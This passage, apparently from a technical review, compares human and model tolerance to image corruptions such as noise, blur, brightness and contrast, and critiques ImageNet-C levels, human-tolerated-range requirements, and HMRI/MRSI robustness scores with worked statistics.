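These experiments allow a rough check of ImageNet-C's level 5. At that level, the contrast corruption leaves 5% of the original contrast. Geirhos and colleagues tested the same setting on greyscale images, and people still named just under half of the objects after a 200-millisecond glance. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, people remained above chance at 3% contrast and fell to chance only at 1%.

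Geirhos and colleagues reduced the contrast to 30% and then added a random number between −w and w to each pixel, so their noise settings must be converted to compare them with ImageNet-C's. When w is 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.115. Relative to the reduced contrast, this is as strong as noise with a standard deviation of about 0.38 on a full-contrast image, which is ImageNet-C's level 5. People named about 46% of the images under stronger noise, with w at 0.35, so they would probably do better at the equivalent of level 5.

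The match is imperfect because strong noise on a full-contrast image pushes many pixels past black or white, which destroys extra detail. ImageNet-C also requires one of a thousand labels, and a person may recognise a dog through the noise but not its breed. Still, people seem able to name the general category at level 5 of either corruption, so *SwordBench*'s decision to leave out that level looks doubtful even for heavy noise.

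## Using the range people tolerate as a standard for models

If people can name objects in badly damaged images, a designer can measure how much damage people tolerate and require models to tolerate it too. Hu and colleagues wrote such a standard for vision systems in safety-critical machines such as self-driving cars. Under this standard, a change to an image that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the model's either. To apply it, they had to measure the human-tolerated range, meaning the corruption strengths over which people's recognition shows no statistically significant drop.

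An earlier version of the idea used a metric instead of viewers. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) separated changes that people cannot see from visible changes that do not stop them recognising the object. They added noise to a street photograph and used VSNR, which estimates visibility, to find the strongest noise that people would miss. It gave a variance of 0.067. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a standard deviation of 0.26, equal to ImageNet-C's level 4 noise and almost 30 times the average threshold in Chen and colleagues' flicker test. Nobody with normal eyesight would miss noise that strong, so a standard based on human sight needs tests with people.

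### Car or not a car

For the 2022 study, Hu and colleagues started with 50 image transformations from ImageNet-C and Albumentations, a software library. They used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to select 45 that could plausibly cause an accident, then narrowed these to the 31 that could vary smoothly in strength. Many of the 31 represented the same hazard, so they kept one for each, eight in all: Gaussian noise, defocus blur, brightness, contrast, frost, JPEG compression, colour jitter and RGB, which alters the colour channels.

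For each transformation, the experiment used 1,000 pairs of an original photograph and an altered copy, covering the full range of visual change (Δv) that the transformation can produce. About 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with a noise mask between images, and answered "car" or "not a car". Five people judged each image, giving 40,000 answers on altered images and 40,000 on originals.

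People make some mistakes at a glance even on clean photographs, so their answers on the originals provide the baseline. The standard should count only the extra mistakes that the damage causes.

No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, so the "before" and "after" answers for a photograph come from different people. Human prediction consistency in this experiment therefore partly reflects ordinary disagreement between people. A model that always gives the same answer to the same image has no such disagreement.

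### Finding the first significant drop

To estimate the range for one corruption, Hu and colleagues sort the image pairs by Δv and divide them into intervals of equal width between 0 and 1. They smooth the results to reduce the influence of outliers, then compare people's accuracy in each interval with their accuracy on the originals. A one-sided binomial test gives the probability of seeing at least that many mistakes if the true accuracy had not changed. If the probability is below 5%, the drop is significant, and the tolerated range ends there. (The rule printed in the paper has the inequality the other way round, but the stated aim is to find where performance drops significantly.)

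Suppose people get 95% of the originals right and an interval contains 100 answers. If their accuracy were unchanged, they would make five mistakes on average. They would make nine or more by chance 6.3% of the time, so 91% accuracy is not a significant drop. They would make ten or more only 2.8% of the time, so 90% accuracy is a significant drop.

The test can easily miss a real drop. If people's true accuracy in that interval were 91%, the test would show no significant change about six times in ten. With 1,000 answers, a fall of just over one point would be significant. The estimated range therefore depends on the amount of data as well as human sight, and a smaller experiment will tend to produce a wider range. Hu and colleagues had 5,000 answers per corruption, which would be 250 per interval if divided evenly among 20 intervals. That would be enough to detect a fall of between two and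 three points in this example.

The table shows their estimates of the highest tolerated Δv. They also tested four corruptions on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images:

| Corruption | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: consistency | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
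| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

The paper's text gives different limits for brightness on ImageNet, 0.80 for accuracy and 0.86 for consistency, without explaining the difference.

People tolerate damage that they can see. At a Δv of 0.91, only 9% of the visual information is left, by VIF's estimate. Viewers would notice such noise immediately, yet their accuracy at spotting cars in a fifth of a second did not fall significantly.

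Colour jitter has a much lower limit. It can change brightness, contrast, saturation and hue together, and VIF is normally computed on a greyscale version of the image. A drastic change of hue might confuse viewers while adding little to Δv, which could be why the limit looks low.

The consistency limits are erratic. For contrast on ImageNet, answers appear to become less consistent at 0.28, before accuracy falls at 0.77, while on CIFAR-10 accuracy falls first. One reason may be that the baseline comes from the least altered 5% of pairs, or about 50 of the 1,000. If people happened to agree unusually often on those 50, ordinary disagreement on more heavily altered pairs would look like a drop in consistency.

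The accuracy limits are lower on CIFAR-10 for all four shared corruptions, probably because small images have less detail to lose. Hu and colleagues warn against using one dataset's limits for another, but argue that the limits apply to new photographs from the same dataset, because curves fitted to random subsets of 60% of the images did not differ significantly from the curve fitted to all the images. This check is lenient because each subset was compared with a set that contains it.

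The limits also depend on the task. In the 16-category data that Xu and colleagues analysed, people's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from their accuracy on undistorted images for only 7 of 65 combinations of distortion and strength. Many of those distortions were strong, and choosing among 16 categories is harder than looking for a car. These differences make the two results compatible, but the 0.91 figure does not show how much noise people tolerate in general.

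### Two requirements for models

Hu and colleagues turn each limit into a requirement. If t_c is the limit for accuracy and t_p the limit for consistency, the requirements are:

- *Correctness-preservation:* the model's accuracy on altered images with Δv up to t_c must be at least its accuracy on the originals.
- *Prediction-preservation:* its prediction consistency on pairs with Δv up to t_p must be at least its consistency on pairs that have hardly changed.

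The second requirement needs no correct labels, so an engineer can check it on unlabelled images from a camera in use.

Both requirements average over the whole tolerated range, so a model could do badly near the limit and make up for it on easier images. How much it could make up depends on how many test images fall at each Δv. Hu and colleagues choose the corruption parameters uniformly, but they note that real conditions are not uniform; heavy snow, for example, matters less for a car in the tropics.

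A supplement to later work, *Reliability Requirements*, adapts the method to systems that locate or outline objects. These tasks need two measures, precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the system finds). The method tests people's precision and recall separately and keeps the narrower of the two tolerated ranges. A system can trade precision against recall, so in principle every trade-off needs its own test. The method uses only the one with the most human data. If a task has several steps, such as finding an object and then naming it, the limit for the whole task is the lowest limit for any step.

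### Why no model passes

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Their calculation for ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise shows how strict this condition is.

ResNet-50 classified 99.53% of the clean images and 99.08% of the noisy ones correctly, a gap of 0.0045. The standard deviation of this estimate was 0.0061. To pass, the model needs a gap of zero or less even after the test adds a margin for uncertainty:

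0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

The result is above zero, so ResNet-50 fails, although its estimated gap is less than half a percentage point. It also fails on prediction consistency, with an estimated gap of 0.0011 and a standard deviation of 0.0045.

With the same margin, a model with an estimated gap of zero would also fail. To pass, ResNet-50 would have had to be a percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, which would put its accuracy above 100%. A model that made fewer mistakes would have a smaller margin, so it could pass, but a model whose true gap is zero would pass only about one time in 20.

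"No model passes" therefore means that no model was shown to have no gap, not that every model was measurably worse on corrupted images. The burden of proof is reversed for people, because their tolerated range extends until the data show a drop. The participants would probably fail the models' test even within their own tolerated range. A fairer test would set an acceptable loss in advance, say two percentage points, and require the same evidence from people and models that their loss is smaller.

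The estimated gaps are more informative than the verdict. On CIFAR-10, the models lost 0.8 to 8 percentage points of accuracy within the tolerated range, and the larger losses are hard to attribute to chance. On ImageNet, the losses were only 0.1 to 0.5 points. Some models were even slightly more consistent across the tolerated range than on nearly unaltered images, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that models can meet the requirements.

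But the small ImageNet losses may hide serious failures. People saw equal numbers of car and non-car photographs, whereas the models' test images came from ImageNet's validation set. If Hu and colleagues sampled that set evenly, only about 1% of the images would show cars, and a model that never answered "car" would score about 99%. ResNet-50's loss of 0.45 points could then mean that noise made it miss as many as 45% of the cars. Having only two possible answers would not by itself produce scores close to 1 if each answer were equally common, though Hu and colleagues give that as the reason for the high scores. Separate error rates for cars and other images would show whether the loss is trivial or dangerous.

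### Scoring the whole range

A pass-or-fail limit does not measure what happens beyond it. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compare people and models over the full range of Δv from 0 to 1. They tested 14 corruptions on 7,718 Mechanical Turk workers, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. The workers gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images (roughly nine per worker) and 50,000 on originals.

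The robustness score is the average accuracy when every value of Δv counts equally. This is the area under the accuracy curve:

R_a = ∫₀¹ a(v) dv

Here a(v) is the accuracy on images whose Δv is v. To estimate the curve, Shen and colleagues divide the range into 40 slices, calculate the accuracy in each and fit a smooth curve that never rises. For a model, the curve starts at the accuracy on clean images. A second score, R_p, uses prediction consistency instead of accuracy. Their version of Δv leaves out the VSNR check for invisible changes.

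Once each slice contains enough images, adding more to one slice does not change the score much. This is an advantage over ImageNet-C, whose average gives more weight to Δv values where its images cluster.

Two further measures compare a model's curve m(v) with the human curve h(v). The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) measures how much of human performance the model matches, and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) measures how far it exceeds people:

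HMRI = 1 − ∫₀¹ max(0, h(v) − m(v)) dv / ∫₀¹ h(v) dv

MRSI = ∫₀¹ max(0, m(v) − h(v)) dv / ∫₀¹ m(v) dv

For example, suppose that people score 90% and a model 80% up to a Δv of 0.8, and that people score 40% and the model 50% beyond it. The area under the human curve is 0.80 and the area under the model's is 0.74. Where people lead, the area between the curves is 0.08, so HMRI is 1 − 0.08/0.80, or 0.90. Where the model leads, the area is 0.02, so MRSI is 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03. Dividing the model's total area by the human total would give 0.925, because the model's lead on badly damaged images would offset part of its deficit on the others. HMRI leaves out the model's lead, so it reaches 1 only if the model is at least as good as people at every Δv.

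### How much of the range ImageNet-C covers

To see which degrees of visible damage ImageNet-C contains, Shen and colleagues count a slice as covered if at least 20 images fall into it. The table gives the share of the Δv range covered by ImageNet-C and by their own test images:

| Corruption | ImageNet-C | New test images |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
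| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

ImageNet-C has almost no images with Gaussian noise and a Δv below 0.5. This fits the earlier estimate that its mildest noise is far above the detection threshold. A model could fail on faint noise without this showing in its ImageNet-C results.

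ImageNet-C's defocus-blurred images all fall between 0.2 and 0.8. In the car experiment, people tolerated defocus blur up to 0.98, so even the strongest blur in ImageNet-C would be within their tolerated range. But for brightness, Hu and colleagues found that ImageNet-C's range was larger than the one people tolerated. The same severity level can therefore be within human tolerance for one corruption and beyond it for another.

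A benchmark with low coverage can mislead when it omits a long stretch of the range and models differ within that stretch. Five well-spaced strengths could still trace a smooth curve quite well, despite the gaps between them. Shen and colleagues' own images also leave gaps for shot and impulse noise, because small increases in the noise parameters produce high values of Δv. They fill these gaps with the fitted curve, so their scores for very mild noise of these kinds depend partly on interpolation.

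### Rankings that change

Some models compare differently on R_a than on ImageNet-C, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the mild noise that ImageNet-C omits. Two versions of NoisyMix, a training method that mixes images and adds noise, have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but the newer version has a higher R_a. A ResNet-50 called SIN, trained on photographs repainted in the styles of artworks, beats a variant called SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C but has a lower R_a.

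Clean accuracy may explain the result for the second pair. SIN_IN_IN was also trained on ordinary photographs, which should help it most when images are nearly clean. ImageNet-C's mildest noise is already too strong for this advantage to raise the model's score much. A test that includes mild damage therefore partly measures ordinary accuracy.

Measuring consistency can also change how models rank. Under Gaussian noise, the vision transformer DeiT-B gets more corrupted images right than ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network (higher R_a), but changes its answers more often (lower R_p).

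The ranking changes that Hu and colleagues report are less convincing, partly because they compare different quantities. The benchmark ranking uses accuracy on corrupted images, whereas their own uses the drop in accuracy from clean images, so a model with mediocre accuracy can move up if its accuracy drops little. They say that RLAT, a CIFAR-10 model ranked first by the benchmark for JPEG compression, falls to the bottom under their method, but in their table it ranks fifth of seven for accuracy loss and first for consistency.

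Some differences are also too small to support a ranking. For Gaussian noise on ImageNet, a ResNeXt model ranks first on the benchmark but fifth of six on consistency. The six consistency gaps lie between −0.02 and 0.11 percentage points, while the standard deviation for ResNet-50's gap was 0.45 points. A change in rank is better supported for JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, where RLATAugMixNoJSD ranks second for accuracy by both methods but last for consistency. Its consistency gap is 6.3 points, compared with 2.2 for the best model.

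Model rankings also vary between corruptions when the method stays the same. Klein and colleagues compared the rankings from 17 human experiments and found that only some pairs agreed closely. A change in the rankings for one corruption is therefore weak evidence that a model is more or less robust overall.

### Where models pass people

On Gaussian noise, no model in Shen and colleagues' study matched human accuracy over the whole range. But DeiT-B, ConvNeXt-L and DINOv2, a large vision transformer, all outperformed people once Δv exceeded 0.85, where the noise has removed most of what people need and their accuracy is falling quickly. Models would get little or no credit for this advantage under a standard that stops at the limit of what people tolerate.

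The results for uniform noise show why it helps to report both HMRI and MRSI. DeiT-B is closer to human performance than the smaller DeiT-S up to a Δv of about 0.8, so it has the higher HMRI. Beyond that, DeiT-B's accuracy falls faster, and DeiT-S has the higher MRSI. An engineer might therefore prefer DeiT-B for moderate noise and DeiT-S for extreme noise.

At least part of the models' lead over people in consistency comes from how consistency was measured. Every model beat people at low values of Δv for Gaussian noise, and three matched or beat them over the whole range. A model's consistency curve starts at 1 by definition, because the model gives the same answer when the image hasn't changed. The human curve compares answers from different people, so it starts lower if they disagree about clean images.

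The largest remaining gaps were for blur. On median blur, ResNet-50 had an R_a of 0.532 and an HMRI of 0.635. Its MRSI was zero, so dividing R_a by HMRI gives the human score, about 0.84. Shen and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 further on roughly 12,000 images with their wider range of corruption strengths, which raised its R_a to 0.694 and its HMRI to 0.828. This narrowed the gap on blur it had been trained on, but *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* found that training on one distortion helped very little with others.

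Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and models is larger than earlier benchmarks suggested, but the newest models they tested date from 2023. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that models now outperform people on some of the corruptions in an older set of human experiments. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best models matched or beat people on most of the new corruptions. Shen and colleagues' estimate of the gap is therefore out of date, but their way of measuring it is still useful.

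### Corruptions that affect people alike

Shen and colleagues found that, across all the corruptions they tested, human accuracy falls slowly at first and then much faster after a turning point. The early decline may be a small, real loss within the range that would count as tolerated in the car experiment. It could also be partly an artefact, since the fitted curve cannot rise. Either way, the end of the tolerated range is better understood as the point where a loss becomes easy to detect than as the point where it begins.

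For some corruptions, the human curves were so similar that Shen and colleagues grouped them:

- *Noise:* Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise.
- *Blur:* Gaussian, defocus, median and glass blur, and a general blur from Albumentations.

Two curves counted as similar if their 83% confidence intervals overlapped, which is roughly equivalent to finding no significant difference at the 5% level. Motion blur was not in the blur group.

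Models may not perform equally well on all the corruptions in a group. Most models' performance was closer to people's on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise, but only at high strengths (Δv above about 0.8), where the models did better with uniform noise. A designer who tested only one kind of noise might therefore misjudge how well a model would handle another, even if people would find the two equally hard.

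The groups could reduce the amount of human testing needed. If two corruptions affect people in the same way, a designer can collect answers for one and reuse them for the other. Shen and colleagues suggest a preliminary test in which people see corrupted images and say whether the same corruption produced them. If people do no better than chance, the corruptions probably belong together. They estimate that this test takes about 5 minutes, compared with more than 5.5 hours for a full recognition experiment.

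The quick test would miss corruptions that look different but are equally harmful, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Two curves can differ even if their intervals overlap, and people may be affected even if no significant drop is found. The noise group should not be extended to every kind of noise, because all four of its members affect pixels more or less independently. Jang and colleagues found that people needed more signal to recognise objects in blotchy noise than in pixel noise.

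### Limits of VIF and online testing

Both studies use VIF to place images on a common scale, so neither covers rotation or other geometric changes. Shen and colleagues consider all 14 of their corruptions suitable, but some, such as glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels, only loosely fit VIF's assumption that corruption reduces contrast and adds noise. They prefer VIF to metrics based on neural networks, such as LPIPS, because its mathematics makes its scope clear, while a trained metric may fail unpredictably on images unlike its training data.

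Corruptions with the same Δv can differ in difficulty, as the very different limits for colour jitter and defocus blur show. HMRI partly allows for this by comparing people and models on the same corruption at the same Δv. If a better metric stretched some parts of the scale and compressed others but kept the images in the same order, it would not change whether people or models do better at each point. It would still change HMRI and MRSI, because it would change how much each part of the curve contributes to the score.

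Online testing allowed thousands of people to take part, which gives a better estimate of average human performance than testing a few laboratory volunteers. However, the researchers could not control participants' screens, lighting or viewing distance. Both studies used qualification tests and checks to exclude workers who misunderstood the task or answered carelessly, but these cannot catch every lapse of attention.

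Careless answers affect the two standards in opposite ways. HMRI compares a model's accuracy directly with people's, so careless answers lower the human curve and make the model look better. The human-tolerated range compares people's performance on corrupted images with their own performance on clean ones. Careless answers add mistakes to both and make a real drop harder to detect, so the estimated range becomes wider and the requirement for models becomes stricter.

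## Corruptions that people see and model accuracy barely registers

People can notice a corruption that is far too mild to stop them naming the object. A model's accuracy can also hold steady under corruption that people easily see, depending on the model, the type of corruption and its severity. ImageNet-C's brightness corruption is a useful first example because its arithmetic is simple.

### Brightness at level 1

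The mildest brightness change adds 0.1 to each pixel's brightness value, or about 25 of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary image file. Nearly white pixels rise by less. The PSNR that Becker and colleagues measured for this severity corresponds to a typical shift of 21 grey levels.

Viewers in Dolhasz and colleagues' experiment could detect an object becoming about 17% brighter. Adding 25 levels brightens a pixel by more than 17% if its original value is below about 150, a range that includes the dark and middle tones of most photographs. A pale sky at 230 becomes only 11% brighter. A viewer with the original alongside can compare any part of the picture, so they should notice the change in the darker parts.

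ResNet-50's loss of accuracy at brightness level 1 is an estimate, because the results table that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 combines the five levels. Multiplying ResNet-50's corruption error for brightness, 57%, by AlexNet's error rate of 56.5% gives an average error of 32.2%, which is 8.3 points more than on clean images. If accuracy never improves as the image gets brighter, level 1 lowers it by at most 8.3 points. If the loss grows in proportion to the added brightness, level 1 lowers accuracy by about 2.8 points.

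Some of that loss may come from extra JPEG compression. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared ImageNet-C's published JPEG files with corrupted images that had not gone through this compression. At contrast level 1, Inception v3 correctly classified 62.5% of the published files and 68.2% of the others. Hendrycks and Dietterich used the published files, so their brightness results probably include a similar loss.

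Newer models lose less. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other systems build on. The table compares two of them with ResNet-50, using the same calculation as above for ResNet-50's losses:

| | ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DINOv2 ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 76.1% | 68.4% | 86.6% |
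| Average loss, brightness | 8 points | 2.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Average loss, JPEG compression | 23 points | 3.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Average loss, contrast | 37 points | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |

The columns are not strictly comparable. ResNet-50's losses are averages over ImageNet-C's five levels, while Liu, Jiang and colleagues averaged over ranges of strength that they considered realistic for photo editing. The gap for contrast is so large that their contrast changes were probably much milder than ImageNet-C's. Their results show that a strong model can lose very little accuracy under ordinary editing, but not how it would do at ImageNet-C's level 5.

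*SwordBench* is a better-matched case because it uses ImageNet-C's own levels. In its heatmap of CLIP's results, accuracy visibly drops only at level 3 and above for Gaussian noise, and at level 4 and above for shot noise, though smaller losses at lower levels may not show up in a heatmap. Even level 1 Gaussian noise is about nine times as strong as the average human threshold in Chen and colleagues' flicker test. People can therefore easily see Gaussian noise at levels 1 and 2, where it has little effect on CLIP's accuracy.

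### Contrast and fog, level by level

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* also reports accuracy at every level for contrast and fog. It tested a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of ImageNet-C, and Inception v3 on ImageNet-C. These are the results without extra JPEG compression:

| Corruption and model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
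|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, Wide ResNet | 94.7% | 94.2% | 93.7% | 92.5% | 85.7% |
| Contrast, Inception v3 | 68.2% | 63.4% | 53.9% | 30.7% | 9.7% |
| Fog, Wide ResNet | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 76.6% |
| Fog, Inception v3 | 67.3% | 63.8% | 59.5% | 58.1% | 51.0% |

The Wide ResNet loses only 2.2 points of accuracy between contrast levels 1 and 4, then another 6.8 at level 5. Averaging over the levels would hide this sudden drop.

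Inception v3's accuracy is much less steady, dropping 7.7 points from 75.9% on clean images even at contrast level 1. That level removes 60% of the contrast. In a photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the resulting error is 0.15, about five times the error at which people noticed a change of contrast in Chen and colleagues' test, so people can see the change that lowers the model's accuracy.

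The two models were tested on different images, with different numbers of categories and possibly different contrast settings, so the table can't show which is more robust. It does show that "level 1 contrast" doesn't lower accuracy by a fixed amount. Inception v3's accuracy falls by only 1.4 points between fog levels 3 and 4, which have the same fog weight in the code.

### Why accuracy can stay nearly the same

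Brightening an image barely affects accuracy partly because many of the simplest filters in a vision network respond to edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour. If brightening adds 0.1 to both pixels, the difference between them doesn't change. It shrinks only when a pixel would exceed the maximum value and is capped there.

Lower contrast does shrink the difference, but normalisation can undo this. Suppose an image has a mean of m and a standard deviation of σ, and the corruption reduces each pixel's distance from m to 40%. A network that subtracts the mean and divides by the new standard deviation gets

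0.4(x − m) / 0.4σ = (x − m) / σ

which is exactly what it would get from the clean image.

Most networks don't get the full benefit of normalisation, because a common method, batch normalisation, uses averages and spreads stored during training, which no longer fit once a corruption changes the image. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), changing these stored statistics raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%. That average covers many corruptions, so it doesn't show the benefit for brightness or contrast alone.

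Training can also make a model less sensitive to one visible corruption and more sensitive to another. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* trained Inception v3 on noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, slightly stronger than ImageNet-C's level 5. The model's average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% on Gaussian noise, barely changed on brightness (68.6% to 68.8%), and fell from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast. A Wide ResNet trained on milder noise had a much larger drop at the strongest contrast level, from 85.7% to 19.4%.

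A second possible cause is that newer models learn from web images that already contain such damage. Li and colleagues made this argument when they designed LAION-C, and it is plausible because websites routinely compress photographs and people often adjust brightness and contrast before posting them. CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text, and DINOv2 from 142 million images.

The evidence for this cause is indirect, because these models also differ from ResNet-50 in size, design and training method. The number of training images can't be the whole explanation. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression changed the internal features of CLIP about twice as much as those of a DINOv2 model with the same design and size, even though CLIP was trained on almost three times as many images. A direct test would train the same model twice, once with the damaged images and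 once without them.

The third cause is that people and models are given different tasks. Brightening a photograph of a car doesn't change its correct label, so a classifier that discards overall brightness can still get it right. People asked to name the object would also say "car". In Hu and colleagues' experiment, human accuracy did not drop significantly until the brightening was severe. Comparing people's ability to see the change with a model's ability to name the object therefore exaggerates the difference between people and models.

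### Features, answers and accuracy

Saying that a corruption didn't affect a model can mean that the model's features, answers, or accuracy stayed the same. Features are the numbers that a network calculates from an image and uses to choose an answer. In a network without randomness, identical features produce identical answers, and identical answers produce identical accuracy. But features can change without changing the answer, and accuracy can stay the same even when some answers change.

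Liu, Jiang and colleagues measured how much corruption shifts each model's embedding, the long list of numbers it uses to summarise an image. They treated each embedding as a point on a sphere of radius 1, corrupted one photograph at several strengths, and found the smallest ball containing all the resulting points. The ball's radius is 0 if the embedding never moves and 1 if the points spread evenly around the sphere.

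For JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.038 for the DINOv2 model and 0.084 for the CLIP model of the same size. Defocus blur moved the embeddings further, and it moved DINOv2's (0.146) more than CLIP's (0.108). Liu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the six models they tested are generally not robust. That is compatible with DINOv2 losing only 0.2 points under contrast changes, because a shift in the embedding changes the answer only if another category overtakes the original one, and a model whose confidence in "car" drops from 90% to 70% still answers "car".

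Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius increased, so an engineer could use how far the features moved to predict the loss of accuracy. Even when the average movement is small, the features of a few images can move a lot, and those images may matter most in a safety-critical system.

### Losses and gains that cancel

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly. On corrupted versions of the same images, it gets 60 of those 800 wrong and 50 of the other 200 right. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, although at least 110 answers have changed.

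Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, measured this effect in 13 models that answer questions about images. Their benchmark, BENCH-C, has 849 multiple-choice questions. They applied 19 corruptions at five levels to each image and compared every answer with the model's answer for the clean image:

| Clean image | Corrupted image | Share of comparisons |
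|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.91% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.04% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.82% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.23% |

Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, but 16.9% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Of the originally right answers, 23.2% became wrong, while 10.0% of the originally wrong ones became right. Some answers in the last row also changed from one wrong option to another.

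Models with similar accuracy losses can differ in how often their answers change. Falcon2 lost 4.0 points and changed 26.3% of its answers, while Emu3-Chat lost 4.1 points and changed 20.4%. Qwen2.5-VL lost the most, 11.5 points, but changed 24.7% of its answers, slightly fewer than Falcon2. Falcon2 got only 44.1% of the clean images right, compared with 66.7% for Qwen2.5-VL, so it had fewer right answers to lose and more wrong ones that could become right by luck.

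Luck could explain many of the corrections. With four options, a model that abandons a wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time. Sui and colleagues also see the corrections mostly as instability. They found that as severity rose, a model's support for the right answer tended to increase on questions it had originally answered wrong, but fell by more on questions it had originally answered right.

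These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions. Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and used three small models to select those whose answers varied most under corruption, while keeping the topics diverse. The rates are good evidence that gains and losses cancel, but they combine mild and severe levels, so they don't show how often this happens at level 1.

A model's confidence can change even when its answer doesn't. Sui and colleagues measure the gap between the model's confidence and 1 if its answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If confidence in a right answer falls from 90% to 60%, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.4. Among answers that stayed right, the gap grew by only 0.019 on average. So confidence fell little for most of these answers, although it may have dropped sharply on some questions.

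### When "unnoticed" means that the output stays the same

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Deep Machine Vision*, define a machine's just noticeable difference (JND) as the largest change to an image that leaves performance on a task unaffected. Their task was classifying the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They sought changes that would not alter the labels four classifiers had given the clean images, even if those labels were wrong.

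To find such changes, they trained a separate network to produce noise for each photograph. The network receives the photograph and a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the four classifiers. Its training rewards it for making the noise strong, placing most of it outside the influential regions, and leaving the labels unchanged. In a photograph of a car, the network can add more noise to the trees and the road than to the car.

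The resulting images had an average PSNR of 9.56 dB. Jin and colleagues compare this with 25 to 35 dB for established models of the human threshold. Pixel errors at the machine threshold are therefore about 6 to 19 times as large as those at the human threshold.

All four classifiers kept their labels on every training image. When Jin and colleagues added random noise of the same strength instead, the classifiers kept their labels on only 15.5%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The tolerance therefore depends on the pattern of the noise. It also differs from tolerance to a corruption, because the network generates the noise using the classifiers' responses.

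On new photographs, the classifiers kept 92.18% of their labels, so the noise was not strictly below the threshold for images outside the training set. The network that adds the noise must also preserve the label, so it might add patterns that reinforce it. In that case, strong noise would not show that the classifiers ignore most of the image. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold concerns whether an image is still useful for a task, whereas the human one concerns whether a difference is detectable.

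*Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* applies the idea to the features inside a network. Its threshold, FeatJND, is the largest change δ to the features f that satisfies

Pr[P(f) − P(f + δ) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − ρ

where P is the performance on the task, ε is the largest acceptable drop and ρ is the acceptable rate of exceptions. With an ε of one percentage point and a ρ of 0.05, for example, performance could fall by more than a point in at most 5% of cases.

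Because this condition is hard to optimise directly, a small network learns to make the change as large as possible while keeping the model's output similar. A fixed weight balances these two goals. A different weight would produce a different threshold, so FeatJND depends on both this design choice and the model.

The predictions were still useful. Most of the models' performance stayed stable until the change reached its predicted size, then fell noticeably. Changes that followed the predicted pattern also reduced performance less than equally strong random noise did, whether the task was classifying images, locating objects or outlining them.

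FeatJND can be used to save storage by rounding features more coarsely where the model can tolerate it. At the strongest rounding tested, the classifier Swin-B scored 69.9% when FeatJND determined where to round coarsely and 33.4% when the same rounding steps were assigned to random places. The total rounding error was the same in both cases, so the size of a change in the features does not determine its effect on accuracy.

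Neither definition can replace a human detection threshold. The noise Jin and colleagues use would be obvious to anyone, and FeatJND changes values inside a network, so there is no image for a person to inspect.

### Contrast in human vision and in models' features

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, compared 45 models with human vision using the models' features rather than their answers. They gave each model pairs of simple images, such as a plain grey square and the same square with faint stripes, and measured the angle between the two sets of features. A larger angle means that the stripes changed the features more. Nine kinds of test covered contrast detection, contrast masking and contrast constancy.

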